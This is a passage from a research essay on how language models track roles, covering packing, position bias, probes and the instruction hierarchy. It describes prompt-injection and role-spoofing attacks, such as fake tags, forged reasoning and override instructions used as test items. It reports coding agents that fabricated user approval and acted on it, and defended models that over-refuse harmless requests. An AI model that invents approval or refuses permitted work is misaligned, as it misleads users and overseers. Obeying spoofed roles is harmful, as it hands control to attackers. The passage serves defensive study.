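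With a document mask, $V(i)$ contains only tokens from the same conversation. Restarting the numbering subtracts the same constant from all their position IDs (12 for the second conversation in the example), so the attention scores and weights stay the same. The first layer's output also stays the same, because rotary encoding does not alter the value vectors. Each later layer therefore receives the same input as before, and the final prediction, loss and weight updates are unchanged. Apart from rounding error, restarting the numbering can't change what the model learns.

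Tests on trained models support this. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* tested four kinds of position ID shift that occur when models are in use, such as those caused by padding. The shifts changed 40 of 948,000 answers from 21 models with rotary positions or another distance-based encoding. Twelve models with a learned vector for each position lost 13–52 percentage points of accuracy when all their position IDs moved by 256. *Spool* (2026), a system for running models on long video streams, relies on the same property. It periodically subtracts a constant from all stored positions, which leaves the attention output unchanged in exact arithmetic as long as the mask stays the same.

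Rounding can matter in very long sequences. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied bfloat16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. They continued training Llama 2 7B with a document mask, once numbering positions continuously and once restarting the numbering at each document. With 128,000-token training windows, restarting raised the score on the long-context benchmark RULER from 64.3 to 65.8 at full length and from 70.9 to 73.3 at half length. With 64,000-token windows, the full-length scores were almost identical, at 69.97 and 70.03.

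They traced most of the rounding problem to the first token. Each score averages several checkpoints from one training run, so some of the difference may be chance. But rounding might give a model a faint cue about absolute position, and at the first token such a cue could affect how the model treats a system message.

Without a document mask, restarting the numbering matters because it changes the apparent distances between conversations. The mask also matters, even when every distance is the same. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the sum in the attention formula has more terms for later tokens. A token's attention weights therefore depend on how many tokens it can attend to, even though its scores depend only on distance.

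Researchers measured how much absolute position helped to predict attention scores after accounting for the distance between tokens. In three models, removing the causal mask reduced this effect by 65–91%. The first token also contributed to the effect. In a Llama model without a causal mask, replacing that token's embedding removed 40% of the remaining effect among the first five tokens.

The effect was strongest in those first five tokens and small after about 25, so it cannot easily explain a decline in Systemness over 100 tokens. A model with rotary positions can also use distance from the beginning token, a cue that remains available much further into the text. The example pack shows how the mask affects both cues. The last column assumes that position IDs continue across documents in the pack.

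| Position cue | "English" | "French", document mask | "French", no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens, including itself | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Distance from the first visible token | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Distance from its own beginning token | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If attention were spread evenly, "French" would put a quarter of its attention on its conversation's beginning token with the mask and one-sixteenth without it. With the mask, the two system messages look the same by all three measures, but without it they match only in their distance from their own conversation's beginning token.

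### A prediction about packing

Suppose a pack holds eight 500-token conversations, each starting with a 50-token system message. With a document mask, each system message comes at the start of its visible context, so a model could identify all eight by treating the first 50 visible tokens as system text. Without the mask, the model could identify only the first this way, because the others come after 500 to 3,500 tokens of earlier conversations.

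The same applies to a model that obeys whatever text comes first. In the two-conversation example, such a model would predict both replies correctly under a document mask. Without the mask, it would apply "Use English" to the second conversation and predict "Hello" when the training data has "Bonjour". Training would then reward the model for finding another way to identify the right system message.

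Masked packing should therefore strengthen the position shortcut, while unmasked packing should weaken it but also let unrelated conversations distract the model. This prediction is untested. Fine-tuning with padding should have the same effect as masked packing, because each conversation also has its own context.

Two studies support the idea that varying the position of instructions weakens position shortcuts, though neither varied the packing. Wang and colleagues had success putting general sentences before the key instruction in training. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trained models to resist prompt injection. When the injected text in the training data always came last, the models learned to ignore any instruction in the final sentence, even a legitimate one. For example, one model replied to a user's request about a rent payment with an empty message. Placing the injections at random before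 or after the data improved nearly all scores on ordinary tasks, with similar resistance to attack.

The effect of unmasked packing should depend on the chat format. If each conversation has its own beginning token, the model can still use a position shortcut, treating text shortly after the latest beginning token as the system prompt. This works for every conversation in the sequence. The effect should be stronger in formats without such a token, such as Olmo 3's, where the model would have to use the role tags or the content.

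Unmasked packing could also teach a model to favour the latest text that resembles a system message. If an attacker puts a fake system message in a user's message, it comes after the real one, so a model trained this way could be more likely to follow the fake.

AnchorAttention, a method from Wang, Liu and colleagues, may offer a compromise. Every document can attend to one shared beginning token but not to the other documents, and position IDs continue from one document to the next. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, a model trained this way in 128,000-token windows scored 77.7, compared with 73.3 for one trained with a document mask and restarted position IDs. If a developer used the method for conversations without their own beginning tokens, system messages would appear at different distances from the shared token and could not attend to other conversations. The model could still detect the start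 of each conversation from the number of visible tokens, and no one appears to have tested how the method affects the learning of roles.

### Other causes of position bias

Models may favour early text even without packing. Information from an early token can reach a later one directly or through the tokens between them, and each extra layer adds more routes. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that causal attention favours earlier positions more strongly as layers are added, regardless of the text's content.

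*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in a simplified model with evenly spread attention. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length and $H$ is the number of layers, its influence relative to the average is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, every position has equal influence, but with four layers, a token 1% of the way through the prompt has about 16 times the average influence and a token at the midpoint has about 6% of the average. Real models have residual connections, which pass each token's own information directly to the next layer, so the formula overstates the effect.

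This bias exists before training, so packing can't be its original cause, but the mask determines which text it favours. With a document mask, it favours the start of each conversation, where the system message is. Without one, it favours the start of the pack, so training has to overcome it for later conversations.

Fine-tuning data can create position biases too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On one benchmark, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. The two models have the same architecture, so causal attention alone cannot explain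 the change.

### Objections to the prediction

One objection is that system messages do come first when people use chat models, so the position shortcut gives the right answer in most conversations, and masked packing matches how the models are used. A model trained on unmasked packs would have to learn a more general rule that might rarely be useful.

The shortcut can still fail in ordinary use, as it did when Wang and colleagues put general sentences before the key instruction. System messages also don't always come first anymore. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how developers can add one partway through a chat, with priority over the user's instructions. According to AWS's page of the same name, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family support this, whereas developers could previously set system instructions only at the top level. Models need to recognise these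 later messages by something other than their distance from the start.

The length of the training conversations may matter more than the mask. When a conversation fills the whole window, no other conversation shares it, so masked and unmasked training are the same. Long system messages also make position a less reliable cue, because the thousandth token may belong to the system message in one conversation and to the user in another. Training on a wide range of lengths, or on system messages that appear late, encourages the model to learn the role tags whether or not the packing is masked.

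The prediction is also hard to check against existing models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with batches of two examples and do not mention packing. If they gave each example its own sequence, every system message opened the context, which is the condition where the shortcut is predicted to be strongest. But they had no unmasked models for comparison, and their starting model had already learned from Meta's own training. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it packed the training data for gpt-oss-20b.

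The *Beam Model Technical Report* discloses how the developers packed the pretraining data, but ordinary pretraining documents have no system messages. The pipeline also scatters the pieces of long documents before packing, so a visible context can start in the middle of a document. A position test on Beam alone could not separate the effect of its mask from the effects of its data and later fine-tuning.

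No one appears to have published a direct test of the prediction. Researchers could fine-tune the same base model on the same conversations with and without a document mask, and repeat the comparison with and without a beginning token for each conversation. They could then put general sentences before the key instruction, as Wang and colleagues did, and measure Systemness for a system message at token 100.

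They would also need to separate position from role. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) has a suitable design, in which the same paragraph appears at the end of the system message, at the start of the user's message, or after the user's question and answer options. Moving the paragraph from the first place to the second changes its role but keeps it before the question. Moving it from the second to the third changes its position but keeps it in the user's message. If the prediction is right, the model trained with a document mask should be more sensitive to position and less sensitive to role than the model trained without one.

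## How models represent who is speaking

Besides position, role tags and writing style are cues to who wrote a text. In ordinary conversations, tags and style nearly always point to the same speaker, so researchers have to separate them to find out which one a model relies on. Two studies from 2026 did this in different ways, with results that seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues found that style overrides tags in models' internal states. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* found that about half of the models it tested internally mark a message as their own even when only the chat template identifies it as theirs.

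### How to build a role probe

At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector called a hidden state. Ye and colleagues' role probes are linear classifiers that take this vector as input. A probe has a weight vector $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role, and it turns the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$ into a probability for role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

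User messages in real conversations have user tags and also tend to sound like questions and requests, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the tags or the style. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary pretraining text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five versions of each passage by wrapping the same words in the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. They excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves, so the probe had to learn how a tag affects the hidden states of the text inside it.

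The researchers controlled for position separately because, in many reasoning models, the final answer follows a block of reasoning, so the assistant version of a passage would start later than the others. They filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the tags in the other versions.

They accepted a probe only if it could identify both the tags around neutral passages it had not been trained on and the roles in real conversations. The results below come from the models' middle layers.

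### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues began with a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to each text's original role.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
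| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Changing the tags made almost no difference. When all the text was in user tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

The researchers then tested four models on 200 real conversations. They kept the users' messages and had each model write its own replies. To imitate a prompt injection, they put each whole conversation inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page.

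| Model | User text in user tags, read as user | User text in tool tags, read as user | User text in tool tags, read as tool | Assistant text in tool tags, read as assistant | Assistant text in tool tags, read as tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% | 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
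| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% | 7.2% |

Inside tool tags, user text still read as 76–88% user and assistant text as 85–98% assistant. If the models relied on the tags to identify the speaker, all of this text would have read as tool output. Ye and colleagues describe the tags as only "weak offsets" to style.

These percentages can hide how much a tag matters, because a probability near 100% can barely move even when the underlying scores change a lot. Moving user text from user tags to tool tags lowered the ratio of the user probability to the tool probability from about 23 to 8 in gpt-oss-120b, from 20 to 4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from more than 1,900 to about 9 in gpt-oss-20b. These ratios are rough because they come from averages, but the tags had a clear effect even though style still determined the most likely role.

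Small details of style can change how strongly text reads as reasoning. When the researchers put forged reasoning in user messages to gpt-oss-20b, the forged text read as 79% reasoning on average. Rewriting its clipped, fragmentary sentences as normal prose lowered this to 42%. Replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%, and removing "we" and "us" lowered it to 75%.

Some of these cues come from the chat template. In gpt-oss, reasoning begins immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from a "The" later in the text. The token without the space strongly raised the reasoning score on its own, but the one with the space did not. The model had apparently learned to associate the missing space, a side effect of the formatting, with reasoning.

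The influence of style also builds up. The forged reasoning began with a low reasoning score, which rose as the model processed more of it.

A plain statement about the source can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages with 212 different framings, including "The following text is from the user" and the chat formats of other models. Only 24% of the framings named the user, but they made up all of the top 5% by Userness. The probe responded to these imitations even though it had been trained only on genuine tags.

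### The same text under different tags

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* instead changed only the role assigned to each text. The researchers wrote 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, with no instructions and no words such as "I" or "you". They placed each description in an assistant, user or system message and followed it with a user message. They tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, using each model's own chat template. The models had not written any of the texts, so they could not recognise them by style.

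The main measure compares distances between hidden states. Write $D_{US}$ for the distance between the user and system versions of a text, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ for the distances from the assistant version to each of them. The ratio for the assistant is

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

A low value means that the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version stands apart. The researchers calculated the same kind of ratio for the other two roles. A layer passed if the assistant's ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of the 75 texts reserved for testing. They measured this both on the text and at the point where the model starts its reply. A model counted as marking its own messages if any layer after the first third passed at either point. Thirteen models did, and in Qwen3.8-27B all 64 layers passed.

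The researchers also tested whether the mark affects predictions. At each token of the message, they compared the model's next-token predictions under different roles using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They then divided the divergence between the assistant version and the others by the divergence between the user and system versions.

The two measures should be related. If $\delta$ is a small difference between two hidden states in the last layer, the divergence between their predictions is about

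$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Doubling $\delta$ therefore quadruples the divergence, and the ratio of divergences should be roughly $1/R_A^2$. Across the 25 models, the ratio grew as $1/R_A$ to the power of 1.57, with a 95% interval of 1.25 to 2.13 that includes the predicted 2.

The third measure is how much of the difference between two versions remains in the last third of the message compared with the first third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size, but the difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. For comparison, the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", and the resulting difference kept 39%.

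They then asked the models, "Who wrote the message before this question?" Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for messages from the other two roles. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those messages than for either other role.

| Models | Number | Median divergence, assistant relative to user and system | Median share kept, assistant minus user and system |
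|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and recognise their messages | 7 | 5.1 | +0.14 |
| Mark them only | 6 | 1.3 | +0.09 |
| Neither | 12 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

All seven models that recognised their own messages were among the 13 that marked them. This would happen only 0.4% of the time if marking and recognition were unrelated. Some of the seven recognised their messages only weakly. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, for example, answered "you" for 17% of its own messages and up to 5% of the others.

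The main test is also slightly unnatural, because it puts an assistant message at the start of a conversation. When the researchers put a user's request before the message, Gemma-4-31B marked and recognised its messages, although it had done neither in the main test. In this version, as in the main test, every model that recognised its messages also marked them.

### Removing and creating recognition

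To test whether the models use the mark, the researchers edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced a hidden state's values along those directions with values from the other version. If $x$ is the state to edit, $y$ is the state from the other version and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions, the edit is

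$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}$$

The rest of the hidden state stays the same. The researchers made these edits in six models, testing one of them with and without written reasoning. Replacing the values in an assistant message with user values cut the rate of "you" to 7% or less in every case. The reverse edit, which put assistant values in a user message, raised the rate by widely varying amounts, closing 9% of the gap between the two roles in GLM-5.3-Flash and 60% in gpt-oss-20b. Edits along random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points.

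The edits did not seem to damage the models in general. The edited models could still report the last number in the message or multiply two numbers, with at least 93% of answers correct.

The mark also affected the model's behaviour in a task where it wasn't asked who wrote anything. In a number-guessing game, one message said that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should have replied "Go ahead" if it had written the message, and made a guess if the user had. Without edits, gpt-oss-20b chose the right role in the initial check. Removing the mark from its own message reduced the share of games in which it acted as the chooser by 36–53 percentage points, depending on the system prompt. Adding the mark to a user message increased that share by 56–72 points. Qwen3.8-27B's behaviour changed less, and under some settings not at all.

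In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits had most of their effect at the tokens that close the message. The end-of-turn marker therefore seems to carry information about whose message it was, as well as showing where the message stops.

### How both results can be true

In both studies, tags affect how the model represents the text they surround. Ye and colleagues' probes had to identify the tags around neutral text, which would be impossible if the tags had no effect on the text's representation. The studies differ in whether the text contains a cue that competes with the tags.

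A simple calculation shows how a tag can determine the role a probe assigns to neutral text but be outweighed by style. Suppose only the user and tool roles are possible. If the user score exceeds the tool score by $z$, the probe's probability for the user role is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose, for illustration, that a tag moves $z$ by 1 towards its own role and that user-like style moves it by 3 towards the user role.

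| Text | Read as user in user tags | Read as user in tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73% | 27% |
| User-like | 98% | 88% |

The tag has the same effect on the scores in both rows. It changes the most likely role for the neutral text but not for the user-like text.

The results for gpt-oss-20b, which appears in both studies, fit this account. The model marked its own neutral messages at 20 of its 24 layers, and after reasoning it answered "you" for 78% of them and for none of the user or system messages. Yet when Ye and colleagues put text the model had written inside tool tags, it still read as 85% assistant. The comparison is not exact, because the 25-model study did not include tool messages or test text in a recognisable style.

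Style is the main cue to who is speaking in some models, but not all. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, asked models whether a message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one test, the researchers put several real messages from different roles inside a single message, so the content suggested the wrong source. In another, they surrounded random web text with ordinary characters that looked like role tags. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake tags did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they do not give a fixed ranking of the models.

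Edelman and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B show how a model can seem to track roles without relying on tags. It got every question about ordinary conversations right and every question about messages with misleading content wrong. In the 25-model study, the same model had no mark and attributed at most 4% of its neutral messages to itself. Both results make sense if the model relies on content, which helps identify the speaker in ordinary conversations, suggests the wrong speaker in the misleading messages and gives no clue in the neutral ones.

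The tag does not fully determine how a model represents the speaker, even within the model's own output. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into simpler features, to compare a model speaking as the assistant, playing a persona and writing a story. The personas kept the main features associated with the assistant, but the story characters lacked them.

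In the models that have the mark, user and system messages lie close together, while the assistant's lie apart. The mark could therefore help a model tell its own words from everyone else's, but it may do less to help the model distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's, which the instruction hierarchy also requires. The system tag does leave some trace, since user and system versions differed somewhat more than versions with one ordinary word changed. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, half of that difference had disappeared by the last third of a short message, much as Systemness in gpt-oss-20b fell with distance from the start.

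### Why models differ

The chat template may be part of the explanation. All seven models that recognised their messages have templates that add something besides the role name to earlier assistant messages. In the gpt-oss models it is a tag for the final answer, and in the other five it is an empty reasoning block. At least seven of the 12 models without a mark have templates that add only the role name.

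Removing the empty block from Qwen3.8-27B's template had a large effect when the model answered without reasoning. The mark remained at only nine early layers, and the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning, the model still attributed 63% of them to itself. In gpt-oss-20b, hiding the extra tokens lowered the rate only from 77% to 61%.

This complicates a comparison in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B do not, although all three have the same architecture. The researchers suggest that the mark forms during training as an agent, where a model benefits from keeping its own records separate from tool results and user messages. But the older models' templates do not add the empty block, so the template could explain some of the difference. Extra formatting is not the whole explanation,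 because phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the mark without it, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B puts tags around its replies but has no mark.

The loss mask is another possible cause, since it usually selects only the assistant's text. The hidden states of models with the mark show the same division between the assistant's text and the rest. For agents, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a post-training guide, recommends including reasoning and tool calls in the selected text.

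Ye and colleagues propose, but did not test, a theory of how the loss mask could create such a division. A token's hidden states normally have to help predict the next token and provide information to later ones. If the loss excludes user text, the states for that text need only provide information to later tokens. The effect is strongest in the last layer, where a token's output is used only to predict the next token. When the mask excludes that prediction, the output gets no direct training signal.

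In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading their own writing and that of other models. One was Olmo 3 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from several training stages. The base model showed no special familiarity with its own writing. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more confident when reading its own writing, but only inside an assistant message. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones, extended this effect to user messages and untagged text.

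G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on assistant messages could be one cause, but they did not compare loss masks, and fine-tuning also changes the data and format. They also tested text the model wrote itself, whereas the 25-model study tested neutral text with an assistant tag.

Training can change how a model predicts user messages even when the loss mask limits the loss to assistant messages. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished user message saying that a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for a harmless or a harmful task. Base models mostly treated the coin as fair. Chat models usually favored the result that led to the harmless task, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it a probability of about 83%. Further fine-tuning on bad advice given in reply to ordinary requests weakened or reversed this bias in models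 that had a clear one, although the loss covered only the assistant's replies.

In Nguyen's tests of Olmo models, the bias appeared when Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct trained on preferences between chat replies. It did not appear at any stage in Olmo 3 32B Think, whose preference training compared stronger and weaker reasoning. Training only on assistant text is standard for both kinds of model, so the content of the training data probably matters too.

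A stronger objection is that most chat models train with this kind of loss mask, yet 12 of the 25 models had no mark. The loss mask may help a mark to form, but it cannot explain why models with the same loss mask differ. The 25-model study does not report the loss masks, so the models without a mark may have been trained differently.

Training data offers a more direct explanation for why models rely on style. If every user message has a user tag and sounds like a user, a model can identify the role from either cue. Edelman and colleagues showed this in a small two-layer model that was trained only on assistant messages after pretraining. It learned to identify roles by content, which worked almost perfectly on ordinary conversations but failed on tool messages with user-like content. After further training on such messages, it relied on the markers between messages instead and failed when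 those markers were faked.

Researchers have proved that a two-layer model can identify roles by content, by any marker that looks right, or only by genuine markers. If the training data never contains fake markers, the last two rules give identical predictions and therefore have the same loss, even though relying only on genuine markers is safer. This holds under any loss mask.

They found similar behaviour in Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning it on misleading content raised its accuracy on new examples of that kind from 0% to 100%, but its accuracy against fake versions of its own tags stayed at 0%. Fine-tuning it on fake tags did the reverse. The two runs differed only in the kinds of attack in the training data, so this is the clearest evidence here that training data determines which cue a model uses.

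Model size is more weakly related to whether a model marks and recognises its own messages. Models with more parameters were somewhat more likely to do so, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but two 9-billion-parameter models had the mark at every layer and five models with 27 to 36 billion parameters did not have it. The number of parameters a model uses for each token made almost no difference. G. and Lindsey found a clearer trend with size in models' familiarity with their own writing, which was absent at about 2 billion parameters and strongest at about 70 billion.

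Neither Ye and colleagues nor the 25-model study describes how developers packed the models' training data. Both tested finished models, so their results cannot show whether packing affected how those models represent roles. We infer that packing is unlikely to cause the mark directly, because neither a pack nor a document mask treats assistant messages differently from other messages in the same conversation. We also infer that packing could more plausibly affect the distinction between system and user messages, which depends partly on position.

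### What linear probes can miss

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so high accuracy does not show that it has found the direction the model relies on. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three methods to find a direction in the hidden states that predicts which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The best accuracies were 81%, 92% and 97%, but the methods produced three clearly different directions.

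G. and Lindsey found a similar problem with uncertainty. They could easily read a model's uncertainty about the next token from its hidden states, but moving the states along the corresponding directions barely changed the uncertainty. The edits in the 25-model study are stronger evidence because they changed the models' answers. Ye and colleagues changed the text and measured how the probe responded, so their readings depend more on what the probe detects. They argue that the readings are meaningful partly because they predict which attacks succeed.

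A role probe's probabilities must add up to 100%, so a high score for one role means low scores for the others. If the probe scores text in a tool message as 88% user, the text most resembles user text by the probe's standard, but the model may still have clear information about the tool tag in another direction in its activations.

How researchers train a probe also affects its accuracy. Edelman and colleagues used Ye and colleagues' approach to build more than 100 probes for each of two models and kept the best. Those probes still missed more fake user messages than probes trained on whole conversations of random tokens, which found over 99% of them without a false alarm. The random-token probes support Ye and colleagues' main claim, because they too were trained only on genuine tags and still classified the fake messages as coming from someone other than the tool. But the test included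 only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, so it does not show how common this confusion is.

Asking a model who wrote a message avoids some of these problems, but an attacker can influence the answer. Edelman and colleagues included an instruction in fake messages that told the model to attribute everything to a tool. Gemma 4 31B then gave the attacker's preferred answer almost every time and Qwen3.5-27B did so 75% of the time, while the probes still detected every fake message.

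## Whether packing can explain role failures

Packing can cause a role failure only if it teaches the model a habit during training and that habit later causes the failure in use. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests both steps for the same packing choice. Many reported failures also come from models whose developers have not described how they packed the training conversations. But packing errors should produce particular patterns of failure, so we can still check whether the reported failures fit those patterns and whether something else explains them better.

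### Models that take their own words for the user's

Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases in which Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a Claude model run commands for the user, wrote the user's reply itself. In the first, Dwyer had asked for a preview of an article and a list of its five worst errors. The model listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article uncorrected. When Dwyer questioned this, the model's reply attributed the message to Dwyer. In the second, the model wrote a question about whether to repeat an incomplete flight search, then answered it as the user, saying they would check the missing routes by hand.

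In each case, the model made two errors. It wrote a message in the user's voice, then treated that message as the user's. Chat software normally stops the model when it produces an end-of-turn token, so the model shouldn't be able to open a real user turn. It can still write something that sounds like a user inside its own turn, but the role tags don't mark those words as the user's.

In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) first blamed the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and carries out its commands. If the harness had put the model's reasoning inside user tags, the model would have been reading the tags correctly. An update to the post reports doubts about this explanation, because people had seen similar mix-ups in other interfaces and with other models. The problem also seemed to occur when a conversation had nearly filled the context window.

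Some evidence supports attributing role failures to the harness. *Claude user role is not human* (2026), an analysis of one project's Claude Code logs, found that 86.7% of the events labelled as user did not plausibly come from a person. They were tool results and other text that the software had put in the user's slot. A model that works with such records has less reason to take the user label as a sign of human approval. However, the labels in a log may not match the role tags in the model's token sequence.

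Notices from the software had no obvious place of their own either. According to *Bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*, a report by LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to model providers, no Claude model accepted system messages partway through a conversation until May 28, 2026, which was after Dwyer's reports.

Other reports suggest that the problem comes at least partly from the model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young described Claude Code monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then changed its monitoring accordingly. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a report on the forum for Cursor, another coding program, describes similar text from Opus 4.7. Because similar behaviour appears in both programs, a fault specific to Claude Code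 is less likely to be the whole cause.

Claude can also write users' messages outside coding tools. In *What Claude saw below*, Pollak collected outputs from a glitch that made Claude produce unrelated text. One read like a user's request to rewrite a story about a duck, and another was a dialogue with speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant".

An example in a reply to Young's post suggests how the harness and the model could both contribute to a role failure. The model asked whether to commit some changes. When a notice arrived that a background task had finished, the model wrote "Yes, please commit". The user objected, and the model replied that the message had seemed to come from the user. The notice had apparently restarted the model while it was waiting for an answer, and the model supplied the answer itself.

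Anthropic later changed how Claude Code handles this situation. According to the release notes, notifications from background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, which prevents the model from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The notes don't identify what produced the approvals. The change was to the harness, but it would help only if the model had been misreading the situation.

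Harness faults can also be hard to find. In an engineering post about other complaints, Anthropic describes a bug that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests and got past several code reviews and automated tests. Finding the cause of a mix-up would therefore require the exact token sequence, which would show whether the harness put the disputed message inside user tags or the model wrote it in the assistant's turn and then misattributed it.

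### A controlled test of attribution

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested whether six open models could identify which words they had generated. For some word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. For others, the user supplied only the first word and the model generated the second. The model then classified each second word as its own or the user's.

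When the question came straight after each pair, the models identified all of their own words correctly. When it came after a whole block of pairs, they identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. Guessing would give 50% on each, so with an average of 57%, they could barely tell the two apart. They also tended to attribute words to the user, especially when they received no feedback on their answers. Without feedback, they identified 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the user's. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

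The lean towards the user is in the same direction as Dwyer's examples, but the task doesn't only test whether models understand role tags. The models repeated the words they were given, so both kinds of word appeared in the assistant's messages. To classify a word, a model had to check whether that word had also appeared in an earlier user message, and the model could fail at this search even if it understood every role tag.

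Packing could contribute to either part of the failure in Claude Code. A model may write past the end of its reply if fine-tuning never trains it to predict the end token, and it learns to write users' messages if the loss covers them. Misattribution could come from cuts that separate a reply from its assistant tag, or from a mask that hides earlier turns, so the model gets no practice using them.

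All of these paths are inferences, and the pattern of failures is evidence against the simplest ones. A model that had never learned to stop would continue past the end of its turn in most conversations, and a mask that hid every earlier turn would affect every follow-up question. But Dwyer saw the mix-up a few times in one day and then not again for months. If packing contributed, it probably left a weak tendency that showed only under certain conditions.

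Nearly full context windows could be one such condition. Developers often cut or discard conversations that don't fit in a pack, so a model may get little practice with complete conversations near its context limit. But long sessions also contain more text inserted by the harness and put more distance between a message and the point where the model has to identify who wrote it, which could also explain the failures. Dwyer gives no failure rates for short and long conversations, so even the link with length is only an impression.

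The best-supported rival explanation therefore combines two causes and requires no packing error. A harness runs the model when no person has spoken, and the model, which learned to predict all kinds of text in pretraining, generates the likely reply.

### Models that ignore the instruction hierarchy

A model can break the instruction hierarchy because it fails to identify who gave an instruction, or because it identifies the role but gives it too little weight. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on the hierarchy makes a model more sensitive to roles by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on data based on OpenAI's original method.

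In their test, the system message described services such as legal or financial advice and gave rules for when the model should refuse. The user then made a request that the model was supposed to refuse. The researchers added an instruction to ignore the restrictions, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message.

| Model | Refusals, override in user message | Refusals, override in system message |
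|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The trained model refused almost every request, regardless of which role had lifted the restrictions. It had apparently learned to refuse in response to this kind of override, whereas the original model treated the two roles somewhat differently. A test with overrides only in the user's message would not have shown this difference, because both models scored almost perfectly in that case.

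The correct response to the system override depends on which of two system instructions should take precedence. In OpenAI's version of the hierarchy, the later of two instructions with equal authority replaces the earlier one, according to a prompt in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). By that rule, the model should have complied whenever the override came at the end of the system message, so the trained model was wrong 99.2% of the time.

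Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, give an exact definition of the hierarchy. Let $A_0$ be all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting down from the highest authority. The set $A_i$ of acceptable replies after considering that role is

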